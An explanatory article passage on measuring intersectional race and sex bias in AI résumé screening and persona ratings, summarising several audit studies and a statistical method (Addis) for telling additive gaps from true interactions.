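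In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and gave the résumés first names typical of Black men, Black women, white men or white women, always with the surname Williams. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the description and tested whether one group appeared more often than chance would explain. Each comparison between groups had 27 tests, one for each combination of occupation and model.

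By race alone, white names did significantly better in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. By sex alone, men did better in 52% and women in 11%. The combined groups gave these results:

| Comparison | First group did better | Second group did better |
|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 67% | 15% |
| White men and white women | 19% | 26% |

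The test by sex alone suggested that women were at a disadvantage, but Black men were the worst-treated group. These results are hard to reconcile because, within each race, women came out ahead more often than men did, yet they did worse overall. Each test used the top 10% of a different pool of résumés, which makes such a reversal possible but doesn't explain why it happened.

The second study used chat models. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, created about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, then had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. The version published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added four other models. These are the GPT-3.5 results, with the chance of getting at least 80, which about 35% of candidates did:

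| Compared with white men | Average score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

If the effects of race and sex added up, Black women would score 0.08 below white men (0.22 − 0.30). They scored 0.38 above white men, so the combination raised their scores. A test by race alone would have found Black candidates only 0.07 points behind, a gap that was not significant at the 5% level. Black women's higher scores hid the penalty for Black men, an example of the cancellation that Kearns and colleagues had warned about.

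The researchers summarized their results for all five models in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Every model gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The effects on hiring would be modest. If white men had a 35% chance of scoring at least 80, the ratio of Black men's chance to Black women's would be about 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

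### Why the studies disagree about women

Both studies found a disadvantage for Black men, but they disagreed about women. One likely reason is that they tested different kinds of model. An and colleagues tested chat models, which developers train to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, and this training may have overcorrected some biases. Wilson and Caliskan used models that only measured the similarity between documents. They also included résumés for jobs up to chief executive, whereas An and colleagues studied entry-level work.

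The two studies also measured different things. Wilson and Caliskan counted how often a difference was statistically significant, while An and colleagues measured the average size of the difference. With enough résumés, even a tiny difference can be significant in every test.

The choice of names matters even more. In Wilson and Caliskan's main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the difference in population. With equally common names, the result by race reversed, and Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The researchers did not repeat the combined tests with these names, so the 27 losses for Black men may partly reflect a penalty for rare names. Such a penalty would still hurt Black applicants whose names are rare, but an employer would need a different remedy.

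### Models released up to 2026

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent replication. The researchers gave 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, pairs of candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for the race comparison, and all but one judged twice as many for the sex comparison.

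The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favored white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. None of the newer models significantly favored white names or men. Nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and ten of the 12 tested by sex favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men in this study but women in the one by An and colleagues. The two studies used different résumés, names and possibly model versions. They also asked the model different questions, and a model can give women slightly higher scores but still call back fewer of them.

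Gao and colleagues also created candidates from all four combinations of race and sex, but reported results for race and sex separately. Their results therefore can't show whether the penalty for Black men has disappeared, since an advantage for Black women could cancel it out in the combined result for Black candidates.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026) did report results for combined groups. Researchers had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary wording, Black female personas averaged 6.80 and Black male personas 6.78, the lowest scores of any racial group. The sexes differed by at most 0.16 points within any racial group, and the researchers found no evidence that race and sex interacted. Black female personas therefore scored lower than white female ones,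 apparently because of race alone.

Comparing named candidates only with each other can miss a penalty they all share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names as a control. A fast version of Google's Gemini scored one underqualified candidate's résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name.

### When two biases only add up

A Black woman's disadvantage may equal the sum of a race penalty and a sex penalty, or exceed it. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues argue in *LLM GerryMandering* (November 2026) that audits of language models often mistake a simple sum for an interaction, in which the combined effect of two attributes differs from the sum of their separate effects.

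Many audits count a combination as intersectional if its members are further from the average than people with either attribute alone. In the earlier example, a bank approves 60% of white men, 50% of white women, 50% of Black men and 40% of Black women. If the four groups are equally large, Black women are 10 points below the overall approval rate of 50%, while women and Black applicants are each 5 points below it. This criterion flags Black women, although their 10-point gap is exactly the sum of the two separate gaps.

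The same error occurs when the answers cover several traits. Suppose a model rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. If these effects simply add, a Muslim woman differs from a Hindu man by three points on one scale and four on the other. The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than either difference alone, so the criterion indicates an interaction where there is none. It can also fail to detect a real interaction if two effects are in opposite directions and nearly cancel.

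A common significance test makes the false alarms worse. The auditor shuffles the group labels among people many times and checks how often the shuffled data produce an equally large result. At the bank, shuffling would give all four groups approval rates near 50%, because it removes the race and sex penalties along with any interaction. With enough applicants, the real figures for Black women would differ clearly from the shuffled ones, which would show that race or sex affects approvals, but not that they interact.

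### The additive screen

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, called Addis, compares each group with the sum of its separate effects. It fits a regression to the answers about every persona (an invented person whom the auditor describes to the model):

predicted answers = constant + effects of gender + age + sexual orientation + class + religion + caste

Every value of every attribute, such as "Muslim" or "senior citizen", has its own effect, but there are no terms for combinations. The residual is the difference between a persona's actual and predicted answers. A group's score is the length of its average residual:

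δ = ‖average of (actual answers − predicted answers) over the group‖

With a single answer, δ is the size of the average difference. For the bank above, δ is 0 for every group. In the loan table from earlier sections, δ is 16 points for Black women, because the regression predicts a rate of 38% and their actual rate is 22%. It is also 8 points for Black men, because the regression treats part of Black women's shortfall as an effect of race. One badly treated group can therefore raise δ for related groups.

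To find out which scores could be due to chance, Addis creates artificial data in which the separate effects remain but the interactions do not:

- It keeps each persona's predicted answers and reverses the signs of the residuals for a random half or so of the personas. If an interaction had pushed a whole group in one direction, the reversals cancel it.
- It fits the regression again and recalculates δ for every group.
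- It repeats this 2,000 times, adjusts the scores for group size and records the highest one each time.
- It flags a real group only if its adjusted score exceeds 95% of those highest scores.

Using the highest score each time allows for the number of groups tested.

The researchers compared the methods on 150 artificial data sets with separate effects but no interactions. With the shuffle test, the usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 groups, and at least one in every data set. Addis wrongly flagged 0.09 groups on average. When the researchers added interactions of known size, Addis found 84% of them, while the usual criterion found 32%, even with the improved significance test. This second comparison favors Addis somewhat, because Addis had already found the added pattern in real answers.

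Addis is less reliable when answers are whole numbers, as they are on most questionnaires. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two attributes adds 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The rounding creates an interaction that wasn't in the underlying scores. On rounded data, Addis raised a false alarm in 20% of data sets, or 40% by a stricter count, compared with its target of 5%. Most of the other published methods the researchers tried raised one in over 96% of them.

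### What the models said about 10,000 personas

For the main audit, Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 Indian personas with six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion, and caste or community. Each persona appeared in a short everyday scene, such as people waiting for a ferry. The models rated 82 statements about the person, such as "This person is the life of the party". The researchers combined the ratings into nine scores for personality, thinking style, empathy, anxiety, and depression. They tested the 738 pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender and queer", that appeared in at least 50 personas.

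On average across 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged 52 groups (7.1%) and Addis flagged 22 (3.0%). Only about nine groups were on both lists, so Addis rejected many interactions that the usual criterion had flagged and found others that the usual criterion had missed. The 3.0% depends on how the researchers summarized the answers. When they used the individual ratings instead of the nine scores, Addis flagged 55 groups (7.5%).

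Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation accounted for a third of the flags, although they made up less than 2% of the groups. In all 13 models, the ratings for queer transgender people differed from the sum of the separate effects of being queer and being transgender. The models generally rated them as more outgoing and less anxious than that sum predicts. The difference in anxiety was small, typically 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

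The researchers also tested some combinations directly by making four versions of the same persona: the original, one with each label changed, and one with both changed. The interaction is then

(both changed − only the first changed) − (only the second changed − original)

This confirmed the result for queer transgender people in all 13 models. The researchers also changed a rich Brahmin, from the highest caste group, into a poor working-class Dalit, from the group at the bottom, and found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models. The main audit had too few personas in most combinations of caste and class to detect this interaction.

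Other findings were less stable. In a new sample of 5,000 personas, only about half of the flagged groups showed significant results again. The lower anxiety ratings for queer transgender people were significant in 10 of 13 models, but they remained in only five of 12 models after one rewording of the requests and in one of 12 after another.

### A gap that is only a sum

When the bank refuses a Black woman because of two separate penalties, she is no better off than if the penalties had interacted. The bank approves 60% of white men and 40% of Black women, but it passes the four-fifths rule by sex and by race, with an impact ratio of 0.82 on each. Addis would find nothing either, because two 10-point penalties add up to the whole 20-point gap. But the ratio between Black women and white men is 0.67, which a hiring audit under New York's rules would report.

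Addis turns Crenshaw's remark about the sum of racism and sexism into a statistical test, but its results shouldn't determine whether someone has a complaint. An auditor should first report the full gap for each combined group, then use the additive model to look for causes and choose a remedy.

An interaction can also help the people it affects. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.46 points higher than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. Rahul and colleagues stress that their method does not measure harm.

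### From answers to decisions

Names are imperfect signals of race and sex because they can also suggest age or class, and some are rarer than others. Removing them from résumés would still leave clues to sex. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often used words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used words such as "repaired" and "competed". An auditor can at least use many names, match them for frequency and check which race and sex the model infers from each.

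Stating the attributes outright avoids this ambiguity but makes the request less realistic, because few real requests give someone's caste, class, religion and sexual orientation in one paragraph. Rahul and colleagues also assigned most attributes independently, which produced some contradictory personas, such as a man described as a lesbian. None of the strongest results came from those combinations. But in every model, the scene with the largest effect on the individual ratings affected them more than any identity label did.

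Nobody has shown that a model which rates a persona as less anxious would treat that person differently in a job application. Even questions about the same résumé can give conflicting results. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the models rated women as better qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé studies of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found none.

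A small difference in ratings can matter when many people score close to a cutoff. In An and colleagues' study, a 0.3-point penalty on a 100-point scale reduced Black men's chance of reaching 80 by 1.4 percentage points. The same penalty would change no decisions if nobody scored near the cutoff. An employer therefore learns most by testing the exact prompt and cutoff it uses, with the same résumés for every combined group, and counting who gets an interview.
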